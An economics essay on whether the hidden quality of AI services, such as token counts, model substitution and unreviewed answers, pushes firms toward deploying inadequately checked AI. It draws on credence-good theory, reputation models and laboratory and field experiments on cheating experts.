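# Market pressure to deploy AI whose quality buyers cannot verify

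## Who buys AI, and what they cannot check

A credence good is a good or service whose quality, or fit to the buyer's need, the buyer cannot judge well even after using it. Car repairs and medical treatment are the textbook cases. Economists have studied markets for such goods since the 1970s, largely because sellers can cheat without getting caught. Many uses of artificial intelligence are also hard for buyers to judge. A company that buys an AI system to answer its customers can see what the system costs and how fast it replies, but it is much harder to see how often the replies are wrong. A seller that saves money by testing less can undercut a more careful rival if buyers cannot tell the difference. The question is whether this pressure leads firms to deploy AI that has not been adequately checked.

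### Goods that buyers can and cannot judge

The classification began with the economist Phillip Nelson, who in 1970 sorted goods by when the buyer learns their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) illustrates his categories with clothes and wine. A coat is a search good because a shopper can inspect it before paying. Wine is an experience good because the buyer learns its quality by drinking it, and can avoid that vineyard next time. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, with repairs as a typical example. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) restates the point that a car owner can tell after a repair that the engine starts, but not whether the car needed all that work. It also stresses that the expert who diagnoses the fault sells the repair,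 because it is cheaper for one person to do both.

The term has since gained two meanings. In one, the buyer does not know what she needs but sees how things turn out. In the other, she knows what she wants but cannot tell whether she got it. Dulleck and colleagues illustrate the second with organic food, tuna from dolphin-friendly fisheries and low-emission electricity. AI services fit both meanings. A tenant who asks a chatbot about a lease does not know what a lawyer would have thought to ask. A firm that pays for a particular AI model knows what it ordered but has no easy way to confirm that it received that model.

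AI can be harder to judge than a garage in one respect, because its mistakes can be harder to notice. A car owner finds out about a botched repair when the car stalls, but someone who gets a wrong answer about a lease may not find out for years, if ever.

### Three ways to cheat and two protections

The standard vocabulary comes from *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006). Undertreatment means the seller supplies less than the buyer needs and the problem stays unsolved, as when a car needs a new engine and the mechanic only adjusts the old one. Overtreatment means the seller supplies more than the buyer needs, as when the mechanic replaces an engine that only needed adjusting. Overcharging means the seller bills for more, or for better, than they supplied, as when the mechanic charges for a new filter but never installs it.

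Two protections can restrain the mechanic. Verifiability here means that the buyer can confirm what the seller supplied, though not whether she needed it, which is why drivers are told to ask for the replaced parts in the trunk. Liability means that the seller must do adequate work or pay when it falls short, as under a warranty. Verifiability rules out only overcharging, and liability rules out undertreatment, so a mechanic bound by both can cheat only by overtreating. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that a garage that is liable but whose work the buyer cannot confirm has little reason to overtreat, because it can do the cheap repair and bill for the expensive one.

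*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) applies the same rules to markets in which a large language model, the type of AI that produces text, replaces the mechanic. Undertreatment here means giving an answer that looks complete but leaves the problem unsolved, as when an accounting assistant classes a shop's purchase as tax-deductible and misses an exception that applies to that shop. It also includes selling a firm a whole system without testing it on the unusual cases the firm will send it. Overtreatment means selling the largest and slowest model for questions that a small one would have answered as well.

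AI suppliers commonly charge by the token, a fragment of text that may be a word or part of one, and the customer sees only the tokens that the supplier reports. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the word "Damascus", which a model may produce as two tokens. The supplier can report four tokens for the same text, so the customer pays double for the word and cannot prove the overcharge.

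Model substitution means serving a cheaper or altered model under the name of the one the customer paid for. It can fall into more than one of these categories. The supplier has only overcharged if the cheaper model gets the answer right, but the customer has also suffered undertreatment if it fails where the better model would have succeeded.

With verifiability, an AI service's customer could confirm which model ran, how many tokens it produced and whether a person reviewed the result, but she still would not know whether the answer was right. With liability, the supplier or the firm using the system would pay when the answer was not good enough. But someone would first have to notice the failure and then prove it, which is a serious obstacle in the case of the lease.

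The garage model also fits AI badly because it assumes that the mechanic knows what is wrong with the car. An AI supplier often does not know whether a given answer is right, and will not find out unless somebody checks. Unlike the buyer, though, the supplier knows how thoroughly the system was tested before release and how much of its work is reviewed afterwards. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention this type of problem, an expert's unobservable effort at the diagnosis stage, in a footnote and set it aside as less specific to credence goods. For AI, it looks close to the central problem. A supplier that tests little saves the cost of the tests and can truthfully say that it knows of no serious faults.

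### The chain of buyers

AI usually passes through several companies before anyone uses it. For example, an insurer's claims desk might run on an automated assistant. One company develops and hosts the underlying model, and a software vendor rents access to that model and builds a claims product around it. Both are AI suppliers, meaning companies that develop, host or resell a model or a product built on one. The insurer is the deployer, the firm or public body that uses the system to serve its customers or do its work. The policyholder is the end customer. Sometimes the chain also includes a relay. *KBF* (2026), which proposes a way to audit AI services from outside, describes relays as resellers that take payment for an advertised model and control which underlying service handles each request.

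| Buyer | What it pays for | What it can see | What it cannot easily see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | Access to a model, often by the token | Price, speed, the text that comes back, published test scores | Which model ran, whether the token count is true, rare errors |
| Deployer | A finished product | Price, speed, cases closed, a demonstration, samples of the work | Errors outside the sample, how much the vendor tested, a change of model underneath |
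| End customer | The deployer's own product or service | Speed, courtesy, fluency, whether the immediate problem went away | Whether the advice was right or complete, whether anyone reviewed it |

*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) presents a theoretical model of competing AI providers in which users observe price and speed, but most cannot act on differences in reliability. Users can also see how fluent an answer is, and people treat fluency as evidence of its other qualities. *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility* (Bailey, 2025) argues that many readers take a fluent answer for a true one, especially inside a search engine or email program they already trust.

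Deployers are both buyers and sellers of AI. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) describes an information gap between the designers or deployers of AI systems and the people who use them, which puts deployers on the informed side. But a deployer that bought its system from a vendor and never tested it may know barely more than its customers do.

A change of model is hard to spot because customers typically have only query access, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains. They send text and receive text, sometimes with a few probabilities attached, but they cannot inspect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A supplier can store those numbers less precisely to save computing costs, and the customer will see the same name on the invoice. Such changes need not be fraudulent. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) lists misconfiguration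 and cost control alongside misrepresentation as reasons why a weaker model might answer.

*Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025) tested fairly directly whether people can learn an algorithm's quality by using it. Participants guessed the number of dots in pictures containing between 942 and 3,084, first alone and then with an algorithm's advice. The algorithm sampled only the edges of each picture, where the dots were sparser, so its estimates were systematically low. In this comparison, 1,263 people each played 16 rounds. Those who received an explanation of the algorithm followed it less but guessed no better, while those who saw the correct number after each round improved. An earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022), concluded that people could not verify the algorithm's quality even after using it,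 and that such advice therefore has traits of a credence good.

A crude dot counter from 2021 is a poor guide to how well people judge a modern language model, but feedback probably plays the same role with both. Advice becomes easier to judge once someone reveals the right answer, and uses of AI vary widely in whether anyone does.

### Some uses are easier to check than others

Computer code is easier to check than most AI output. A program runs or crashes, and a programmer can write tests for it. But Zhang and colleagues note that a solution may fail only in edge cases, which the buyer may not meet for months. Code is perhaps best seen as partly an experience good, whose quality buyers learn by using it, and partly a credence good, whose quality they may be unable to judge even after use.

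An automated refund decision is moderately hard to check. The customer knows whether the money came, but she may not know whether the company's rules entitled her to more. If the system turned her down, she may never learn that it should have paid. The deployer can check any single decision in minutes by having a trained clerk read the file against the policy, but doing this for every request would lose much of the saving that made the automated system attractive.

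Medical and legal advice are among the hardest for buyers to check. Recognising a wrong drug dose takes a physician, and recognising an invented court case takes a lawyer or at least a careful search. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) argues that a market of generic reviewers cannot do this work, because the reviewer needs both the expertise and the context. It also argues that busy organisations need such reviews hundreds or thousands of times a day. A second opinion from another AI model costs very little, unlike one from a second garage or surgeon. If the models disagree, the user knows to be careful, but she still doesn't know which one is right. Two models may also make the same mistake.

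*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats these differences as differences in the cost of verification, which rises when feedback comes late or the necessary experts are scarce. The paper suggests that chatbots and image generators found customers early because people could check their output intuitively and with almost no effort. That seems right for images, but chatbot users can check an answer this way only if they already know roughly what a good one looks like.

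In customer support, the person who uses the service is not the one who buys it. For the caller, a support call is partly an experience good, because the caller finds out whether the internet connection comes back. The client firm that pays for the call was not on the line. It sees cost per call, average duration, the share of cases marked as closed, and satisfaction scores from the callers who responded. A caller who gave up and a caller whose problem went away can look alike in those figures. The economist Yoram Barzel illustrated the general problem with an orange. It can be weighed accurately at little cost, but the buyer cares about the juice and the taste, which the skin hides, and a grower who knows more than the buyer can profit from that.

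Firms were buying work whose quality they could not fully check long before they bought AI. In business-process outsourcing, a firm pays another company to run a function such as customer service or claims handling. Offshoring moves a function to another country, either to an outside company or to a captive centre, which the firm owns and staffs itself. An offshore call centre run by a contractor is a fair comparison for AI because the client buys largely on price and does not see the work being done. The client judges the work from a sample of calls and from a service-level agreement, a contract clause that sets measured targets, such as how quickly someone picks up, and ties payments or penalties to them. The industry also offers decades of evidence about what happened to quality. AI is harder to monitor in one respect, because a supplier can switch models between one request and the next,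 while a contractor could hardly replace its whole staff overnight without the client noticing. But an AI system can also keep a written record of every conversation, which gives the client plenty of material to check.

### What would count as evidence

AI systems make mistakes, as do the people they replace, so errors alone don't show that a firm checked too little. Here, AI counts as inadequately checked if more testing or review would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented, including harm to customers. Suppose a support system answers 100,000 questions a year and 1 per cent of its answers contain bad advice that costs the customer $50. The yearly harm is $50,000, and a review that catches half of those errors would prevent $25,000 of it. Skipping the review is reasonable if it costs $40,000, but if it costs $10,000, a firm that skips it is deploying inadequately checked AI,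 even if the firm itself saves money.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that firms will skip too much verification. It argues that as the cost of automation falls faster than the cost of verification, economic pressure favours "unverified deployment" and hidden risks build up. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* holds that organisations cannot commit to AI without also committing to verify it, and that they should do so in-house. This reads better as advice than as a forecast, because nothing stops a firm from adopting AI without verifying it.

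Outsiders rarely see both what a skipped check would have cost and what harm it would have prevented, so the evidence has to be indirect. Market pressure is a more likely explanation for skipped checks if firms check less where buyers cannot see errors than where they can, if sellers who skimp keep their customers, and if quality improves once sellers have to pay for failures. It is a less likely explanation if sellers check carefully anyway to protect their reputations, or if deployers test work that buyers cannot see as carefully as work they can.

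The presence of bad AI would be weak evidence that firms deploy it because buyers cannot verify its quality, since it could have other causes. A deployer may trust a vendor's demonstration and misjudge what it bought. Customers may know that the service is worse and accept it for a lower price. If firms deploy poor systems just as readily where every customer can see the failures, haste or enthusiasm is a better explanation than hidden quality.

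## How price competition can make checking unprofitable

The argument that hidden quality drives out good sellers began with Akerlof's (1970) *The Market for "Lemons"*, which imagines used cars that range evenly from worthless to very good. To put the example in dollars, suppose the best car is worth $2,000 to its owner, and every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. Every car should then change hands. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all the cars have the same price. If that price is $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so buyers will not pay $1,000. Lowering the price drives away the best of the remaining cars, so the average car is always worth a quarter less to a buyer than its price, and no cars are sold.

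Akerlof counts this lost trade as part of the cost of dishonesty, along with the losses of cheated buyers. He also points out that when buyers judge by average quality, a seller who offers something better raises the average and so shares the reward with every other seller.

An AI supplier decides how much to test its system, whereas a used car already has its faults when it reaches the market. This arguably makes the problem worse for AI, because if tested and untested systems sell for the same price, a supplier that pays for testing earns nothing extra.

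### A market in which the cheap treatment wins

Dulleck and colleagues give a numerical example of a market in which sellers choose the quality of their work. Solving a buyer's problem is worth 10 to her. Half of buyers have a big problem, which only a full treatment costing the seller 6 will solve. The other half have a small problem, which a cheap treatment costing 2 will solve. The buyer does not know which problem she has and cannot confirm which treatment the seller provided, and the seller owes her nothing if the treatment fails.

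An honest seller gives each buyer the treatment she needs, which costs him 4 on average, so he must charge at least 4. A dishonest seller gives everyone the cheap treatment and charges 3. His buyers have an even chance of a solution. That chance is worth 5 to them, so they come out 2 ahead on average. A buyer would come out 6 ahead on average if she paid 4 for honest treatment, but anyone who charges 4 can also supply the cheap treatment and keep the difference. She therefore expects a treatment worth 5 at any price and goes to the seller who charges 3.

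Each of these sales creates a surplus of 3 (the value of 5 minus the cost of 2), while honest treatment would create 6. The buyers with big problems bear the loss, since they pay 3 and get nothing.

Competition does not create the dishonesty in this example. If each buyer faces a single seller and both can earn 1.6 by staying out of the market, the theory predicts no trade, because a cheating seller could charge at most 3 and would earn only 1. Competing sellers can serve several buyers each, which makes the low price worthwhile. Nearly everyone then buys, and nobody gets the full treatment. (In the laboratory, some sellers stayed honest anyway.)

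In theory, this market works and competition does no harm if sellers are liable for failures or buyers can verify which treatment they received. With liability, a lone seller would charge 8, while competing sellers would mostly charge 5 and still solve every problem. If buyers can verify the treatment, competing sellers would mostly charge 3 for the cheap one and 7 for the full one. They would earn 1 on either, so they would have no reason to supply the wrong one.

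For AI, the full treatment could be an answer that a person has reviewed, and the cheap one an unreviewed answer from the model. An AI supplier often cannot tell which answers are wrong, so to be safe it has to review them all, which raises its cost per buyer from 4 to 6. The surplus from careful service then falls from 6 to 4, compared with 3 for no review. The careless seller's price of 3 is then 3 below the careful seller's cost instead of 1. A reliable way to pick out the hard questions would therefore be valuable and would make careful suppliers harder to undercut.

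### How much a seller must have to lose

Most firms hope to sell to the same customers again, so a supplier that skimps on checking puts future business at risk. Whether this keeps it honest depends on how much it earns from that business and how likely customers are to find out.

Suppose a supplier earns a margin m in each period when it checks its work, and saves a further s if it does not. Buyers catch a skipped check with probability d, and once they do, the supplier loses all later business. A dollar in the next period is worth δ dollars to it today. Skipping the check once gains s. The profits at risk begin in the next period and are worth δm/(1 − δ) today, and the supplier loses them with probability d. Honesty pays only if s is no larger than dδm/(1 − δ), which means that

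m ≥ s(1 − δ)/(δd).

Suppose the supplier answers customers' questions, handles the same number of conversations each year, and saves $0.20 per conversation by not checking. The table shows the margin it needs per conversation.

| Value today of a dollar next year | Buyers catch it with 50% probability each year | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.99 | under $0.01 | $0.02 | $0.20 |
| $0.90 | $0.04 | $0.22 | $2.22 |
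| $0.50 | $0.40 | $2.00 | $20.00 |

If a checked conversation costs $1 to supply and δ is 0.9, an honest supplier must be able to charge about $1.22 when the chance of detection is 10 per cent, and about $3.22 when it is 1 per cent. A rival that skips the check spends only $0.80. The bottom row might describe a start-up that could run out of money within the year and so has little reason to protect its reputation.

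Late discovery has much the same effect as unlikely discovery. At δ = 0.9, the supplier needs a margin of only about 2 cents if buyers always find out within a year. That rises to about 37 cents if they always find out but take ten years, as might happen with bad advice about a lease, because the supplier can save the $0.20 for a decade before it loses anything.

These results follow from *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), an early version of an article published in 1983. In the simplest form of its model, buyers judge a seller by the quality it supplied last time. A seller of good products must earn a premium equal to the interest rate times the amount it could save by switching to the worst quality the law allows. Like a higher interest rate, this premium increases when quality is slow or difficult to detect, or when buyers purchase infrequently.

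In Shapiro's model, a new firm has to sell good work at the price of bad work until buyers trust it, and the premium it earns later only repays that early loss. This may be hard on a careful newcomer to the AI market, which must pay for checking long before it can charge for it.

The formula also understates the margin honest sellers need, because it assumes that buyers never drop them by mistake. A well-checked AI system still makes errors, and a customer who finds one cannot be sure that the supplier skimped. Suppose an honest supplier has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing its customers through such a mistake, and skimping adds 10 percentage points to that chance. Because an honest reputation is then worth less, the margin needed at δ = 0.9 rises from $0.22 to about $0.32.

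A seller who is caught may still keep the customer. *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) models customers for whom returning to the same expert costs less than finding a new one. An opportunistic mechanic may then treat a serious fault with a cheap repair that he knows will fail. The customer accepts because the price is low, and when the car breaks down again she returns and pays for the expensive repair. Having a larger share of honest mechanics can leave customers worse off, because customers become more trusting and the remaining cheats exploit that. A firm that has built its customer records around one AI vendor's product may be in a similar position. If it discovers errors but switching would take months, it may buy the vendor's more expensive version.

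### Whether competition removes the margin

In a perfectly competitive market, price just covers cost, so sellers earn no margin. Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) shows that a seller then always gains by cheating if buyers cannot judge quality before they pay. Customers in the model tell one another about any cheating immediately and at no cost, but a seller with no margin loses no profit when they leave. Buyers who understand this will pay only for the minimum quality that they can confirm in advance.

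In Klein and Leffler's basic model, honest selling survives price competition because buyers know what good work costs and how large a margin keeps a seller honest. They take any price too low to include that margin as a sign of cheating and refuse to buy, so no seller gains customers by undercutting. Sellers compete for the extra profit in other ways, such as advertising or expensive shop fittings. These investments lose their value if customers leave, which gives sellers a reason to stay honest.

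The claim that competition wears the margin away therefore holds only if buyers do not know what an honest service has to cost, which is probably true of most AI buyers. An AI service may be cheap because it runs a smaller model, because its computers are more efficient, or because nobody reviews its work, and the price alone does not show which. Klein and Leffler recognise that when buyers are unsure of costs, a high price may only mean that the seller is inefficient. A deployer that receives bids of $0.80 and $1.22 per conversation, with similar demonstrations, has no obvious reason to distrust the cheaper one.

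AI may also weaken a more technical part of Klein and Leffler's argument. Cheats collect a higher price just as honest sellers do, so a margin large enough to keep sellers honest is sure to exist only if cheating does not let a firm expand its output too much. With an interest rate of 5 per cent, the extra output must stay below about 20 times what the firm would sell honestly. Klein and Leffler thought most products would easily meet this condition, because production costs usually rise steeply long before that point. A supplier that has a trained person review every answer can grow only as fast as it finds reviewers. If it drops the review, it can take on as many customers as its computers can serve, so an expansion of that size is at least conceivable.

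### Effort goes to what the buyer measures

So far the seller has chosen between good and bad work, but most services have several kinds of quality, and buyers can measure some of them quite well. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study a worker who divides limited attention among several tasks. Higher pay for one task draws attention away from the others. They cite critics of a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, who feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Similarly, a factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces of lower quality.

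In their model, the case for rewarding a task the buyer can measure weakens as the competing tasks get harder to measure. The best contract may even be a fixed payment that doesn't depend on measured results.

Suppose a deployer pays a vendor for each support case that the vendor's AI closes within five minutes. The vendor's engineers then have good reason to work on making the AI close more cases faster, which leaves them less time to check whether its answers were right. This can happen without the vendor deceiving anyone, since it is delivering what the contract rewards, and both sides may be pleased with the figures for quite a while.

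A flat fee would remove the temptation to chase the targets, but it would not give the vendor a reason to check. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting tasks that are easy to measure in one job and tasks that are hard to measure in another. A deployer could pay one team for speed and pay the people who review answers a fixed salary. Their theory suggests that firms should often keep hard-to-measure work in-house, where incentives are weaker. This fits earlier findings that electronics companies tend to employ their own sales staff instead of outside agents when part of the selling is hard to measure. By the same reasoning, a deployer could safely buy a system that routes calls but might do better to run its own complaints assistant.

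### When competition improves quality

The opposing case starts from the assumption that a supplier loses customers when they catch it doing bad work. Customers can leave only if they have another supplier to go to. A monopolist may earn a large margin and still have little to fear, because dissatisfied customers will stay. Competition therefore reduces the profit a supplier has at stake, but makes the threat of losing it believable. More rivals can improve checking if customers previously had no alternative, and can weaken it if customers could already leave but rarely noticed bad work.

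Where buyers notice bad work quickly, the margin needed to make checking profitable is so small that even tough price competition is unlikely to remove it. A margin of 2 cents per conversation was enough when detection within the year was certain. Buyers of experience goods ordinarily do notice quickly, and Dulleck and colleagues cite laboratory markets for such goods in which competition raised quality further than reputation alone did. In theory, competition and reputation together can support honest treatment even in their own market, which has neither liability nor verifiability, if buyers pay 5 instead of 3 in the earlier rounds and return to sellers who treated them well.

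Well-known deployers have more to lose than the price of one conversation. Suppose a bank earns $200 a year from a customer who contacts its AI assistant once a year, and saves $0.20 per conversation by not checking the assistant's work. At δ = 0.9, checking pays if skipping it would drive away one such customer in 9,000. The bank has a much stronger reason to check than an obscure vendor that earns a few cents per conversation. This calculation assumes that the customer learns of the mistake and blames the bank.

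Klein and Leffler note that a firm can also stay honest on a smaller margin if its customers expect it to grow, because it has more future business to protect. If sales grow by 5 per cent a year, the margin needed in the main example falls from $0.22 to about $0.12. The AI market has grown quickly, which gives a supplier a reason to protect its reputation if it expects to share in that growth, but not if it expects a rival to replace it soon.

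Checking may also be cheap. If it costs 2 cents per conversation instead of 20, the margin needed is a tenth as large. Running a program's tests automatically costs a coding assistant's supplier little each time, and may save it money by catching faults before customers complain. If it does, a supplier that cares only about profit would check.

In *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, Shapiro (1982) finds that reputation can work only imperfectly, because its rewards for good work come late. The argument that reputation protects quality is strong for a coding tool sold by a large company, but much weaker for legal advice from a little-known vendor, where errors take years to surface and a proper review needs a lawyer.

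### Models of AI markets

Zhang and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to two competing AI providers. Each provider chooses between a cheap system and a more reliable one, which costs more to run, responds more slowly and requires an initial investment. A provider that chooses the reliable system can buy a truthful certificate of its quality, but only some users understand the certificate. The other users notice that the system is slow and give it no credit for making fewer mistakes. The providers then set their prices.

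Suppose better reliability is worth $2 to each user, the added delay is a $0.20 inconvenience, and the reliable system costs $0.40 more per user to run. Switching a user to it creates a net benefit of $1.40. But if only a fifth of users understand the certificate, the average user will pay only $0.20 extra for the reliable system: a fifth of $2, minus $0.20 for the delay. That does not cover the additional $0.40, so neither provider offers it. At least 30 per cent of users would have to understand the certificate for the extra revenue to cover the running cost, and more if the initial investment is large.

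Zhang and colleagues describe a quality trap, in which both providers sell the cheap system even though users and providers together would gain if one of them sold the reliable one. They add that more competition may simply lead providers to compete harder on price and speed, which users can see.

Reliability is missing from this market because too few users can recognise it. The paper's equations suggest that tougher price competition is not the cause of the trap. The profit formulas imply a limit on how much a provider would invest to become the reliable one, and if anything, that limit rises slightly as users find the two products easier to swap. This weakens the broad claim that price competition makes suppliers skimp on quality, but supports the narrower claim that they skimp where buyers cannot recognise it.

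The model has only one round of sales, so reputation plays no part. It also assumes that certificates are always true, and that users who do not understand a certificate learn nothing from seeing that a provider has one. Reputation would probably help the careful provider, while misleading certificates would hurt it. The size of the problem depends heavily on how many real users understand such certificates, and Zhang and colleagues offer no data on this.

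In the core model of *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, firms automate a task when AI can do it for less than a worker's wage, and they can afford to verify the result if that costs less than a fixed budget. The checker's wage, late feedback and scarce expertise all add to the cost of verification. More computing power makes tasks cheaper to automate but not cheaper to verify. Suppose firms can afford to verify 40 per cent of all tasks. If AI becomes cheap enough to automate 80 per cent of tasks instead of 30 per cent, at least 40 per cent of all tasks will be cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.

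The paper also gives two reasons the gap could widen. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing the routine parts, so automating those parts leaves fewer experienced checkers later. Firms may also use AI to check AI, which lowers the apparent cost of verification. But if the two systems have similar blind spots, the checker will miss many of the first system's mistakes, and the firm will become more confident without good reason.

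The paper's prediction of unverified deployment does not come from competition between sellers in its core model, though. In that model, wages and the verification budget are fixed, and firms use AI wherever it is cheaper than a worker, whether or not anyone can afford to check the result. A firm that expected to pay for its mistakes would leave some of those tasks to people or spend more on verification. It is reasonable to conclude from the model that the range of tasks open to unchecked AI will grow, but how much of that range firms use will depend on what their mistakes cost them.

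## What experiments on expert markets found

In theory, the market with the cheap and full treatments works if it has either liability or verifiability. With neither, competition leaves every buyer with the cheap treatment. Dulleck and colleagues tested these predictions on 936 students, using the same costs and values. They ran 16 versions of the market, covering every combination of liability, verifiability, competition and reputation, here meaning that buyers could recognise a seller they had dealt with before. In each group, four buyers and four sellers traded for 16 rounds, and participants earned €14 on average. A computer paired each buyer with one seller per round, except in the versions with competition, where buyers saw all four sellers' prices and chose.

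Anyone could stay out of a round and collect 1.6 points. Efficiency is how much buyers and sellers gained over staying out, as a share of the most they could have gained. The table leaves out the versions with reputation.

| Safeguard | Competition | Buyers who traded | Big problems undertreated | Average high price accepted | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 45% | 53% | 7.28 | 18% |
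| None | Yes | 73% | 73% | 5.73 | 13% |
| Verifiability | No | 50% | 60% | 7.70 | 16% |
| Verifiability | Yes | 88% | 53% | 6.41 | 34% |
| Liability | No | 82% | none possible | 8.00 | 84% |
| Liability | Yes | 99% | none possible | 5.72 | 92% |
| Both | No | 82% | none possible | 7.96 | 81% |
| Both | Yes | 98% | none possible | 6.19 | 88% |

Liability worked about as well as the theory predicted, and verifiability on its own had almost no effect. But the software in this experiment enforced liability perfectly. It did not let a seller give the cheap treatment to a buyer with a big problem, so nobody had to notice or prove a failure.

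Verifiability failed largely because of how sellers set their prices. It works only if a seller earns the same on both treatments, as with prices of 6 and 10, which both leave a profit of 4. Only about 4 per cent of the price pairs met this condition. The most common pair was 6 and 8, which splits the gains evenly if the seller is honest but rewards undertreatment, because the seller earns 4 on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the full one. Similarly, a customer who could confirm which AI model answered her might still get a weak model if the supplier earned more on it.

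Some sellers were dishonest even when both treatments earned them the same profit. With the cheap treatment priced at 4 points and the expensive one at 8, a seller earned 2 points on either, yet 38 per cent of buyers who needed only the cheap treatment got the expensive one. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that some sellers disliked being worse off than their customers. The cheap treatment would have left the buyer with 6 points and the seller with 2, while the expensive one left both with 2.

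Many sellers were more honest than the theory assumes. With no safeguards and no competition, 27 per cent of sellers gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds, and roughly as many gave the cheap one every time. That was enough honesty to keep buyers coming back, even though they would have done much better to stay out. At the observed rate of undertreatment, a purchase solved the problem about 73 per cent of the time and so was worth about 7.3 points. Buyers paid 7.1, which left them about 0.2 points, compared with the 1.6 they would have received for staying out.

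### What competition changed

The first two rows of the table are consistent with the theory's account of price competition, but only the changes in price and trade are statistically significant. Prices fell, trade grew, undertreatment rose by 20 percentage points and efficiency fell slightly. Members of a group affect one another, so each group of eight counts as one observation, and the comparison has only twelve groups without competition and six with it. When buyers could verify the treatment, undertreatment was lower with competition, at 53 per cent compared with 60 per cent without it. Dulleck and colleagues conclude that competition neither reduced nor increased cheating overall.

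The analysis of individual sales gives the price argument some support. Undertreatment was more common when the seller's high price was lower, and this link was stronger under competition. Competition had no clear effect of its own once the analysis controlled for prices, so it may have made treatment worse by pushing prices down. But sellers chose their own prices, so a seller who already meant to cheat could have posted a low price to attract buyers. The safest conclusion is that competition greatly lowered prices without improving the service.

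More trade did not raise efficiency, because a bad sale creates little value. If a seller gives every buyer the cheap treatment, each sale creates 3 points on average, slightly less than the 3.2 points the buyer and seller would earn in total if they did not trade.

When sellers faced both liability and competition, buyers got nearly all the gains. Buyers earned 4.56 points per round, compared with 2.12 under liability alone. Sellers earned 1.23, less than they would have made by staying out of the market. In a real market, some sellers would presumably leave and prices would recover, so the 92 per cent efficiency may be higher than such a market could sustain.

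In the market with no safeguards and no competition, letting buyers recognise sellers, so that sellers could build reputations, raised trade from 45 to 63 per cent and cut overcharging, but undertreatment stayed at 56 per cent. When competition was added as well, undertreatment was 64 per cent and efficiency was 14 per cent.

Reputation has worked better in laboratory markets for experience goods, and Dulleck and colleagues think this is because buyers in those markets always find out when a seller cheats. In the credence market, any treatment solves a small problem, so a buyer who has one learns nothing about whether the seller would have cheated her on a big one. The experiment also limited reputation by letting each buyer know only her own history with a seller, so public reviews might have worked better.

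### Cheating in real markets

*Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas 2013) describes a field experiment on taxi drivers in Athens who, unlike students in a laboratory, did not know they were being studied. Five undercover passengers took 348 rides on 16 routes, travelling in threes. One asked for the destination in Greek, as a local would. Another also spoke Greek but added that he did not know the city. The third said the same in English. Because fare rules are the same all over Greece, only the English speaker appeared not to know them.

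Most drivers were honest. Drivers hardly ever took the locals on detours, while the other two passengers' detours were about twice as long on average. Drivers also used false surcharges or the wrong tariff to overcharge about one in five of the English speakers and about one in twenty of the Greek speakers.

A taxi ride is a good test because a driver who takes a detour can hardly blame a mistake about what the passenger needed. In the working paper *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2011), Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues report that the three passengers set off a minute or two apart, each with a hidden GPS logger that recorded the route. They estimate that a minute of detour earned the driver about €0.37 after fuel, compared with €0.16 for a minute stuck in traffic. The working paper covered 174 rides and also reported that drivers cheated passengers in suits more. The published *What Drives Taxi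 Drivers?* (2013), which had a larger sample, found no such effect of passengers' apparent income.

The passengers wanted the same ride and differed mainly in what they seemed to know, which suggests that hidden quality was the cause. But the study cannot show that price competition was responsible, because the Greek state sets the fares.

Sellers also charged more when someone else was paying. In a later taxi experiment, Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter's *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, passengers who mentioned that they would be reimbursed paid an average of 7 per cent more. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016), in *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers*, found a much larger effect in computer repair. Repairs cost 80 per cent more when customers told the shop that an insurer would pay, according to the University of Cologne's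 *Expensive services for insured customers*. Most of the difference came from unnecessary parts and charges for hours that nobody had worked. AI sellers may similarly overcharge a manager who is spending a departmental budget, for example by padding token counts.

Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, tested whether buyers in the same trade, computer repair, could protect themselves by learning more. Customers who arrived with a correct diagnosis from the internet paid no less than others, and those who arrived with a wrong one paid more than twice as much. Online ratings helped more than knowing something about computers, provided that somebody had filtered the reviews. Shops with good ratings among the reviews that the website Yelp recommended charged less, but good ratings among the reviews it did not recommend went with higher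 prices. Customers can rate only what they notice, however, so ratings of an AI legal adviser may mostly measure how helpful it sounded.

These field studies mainly found sellers doing too much or overcharging, while the main problem in the laboratory was sellers doing too little, which is the closer match to unchecked AI. Dulleck and colleagues point out that sellers of many real services, such as medical treatment, do not set their own prices, and that those prices may make the larger treatment more profitable. They also cite a study of American garages by the economist Henry Schneider, which found all three kinds of cheating, including mechanics who ignored urgent defects. However, Schneider could not rule out that some of those mechanics were incompetent. Anyone who studies errors in AI services will have the same difficulty telling cheating from incompetence.

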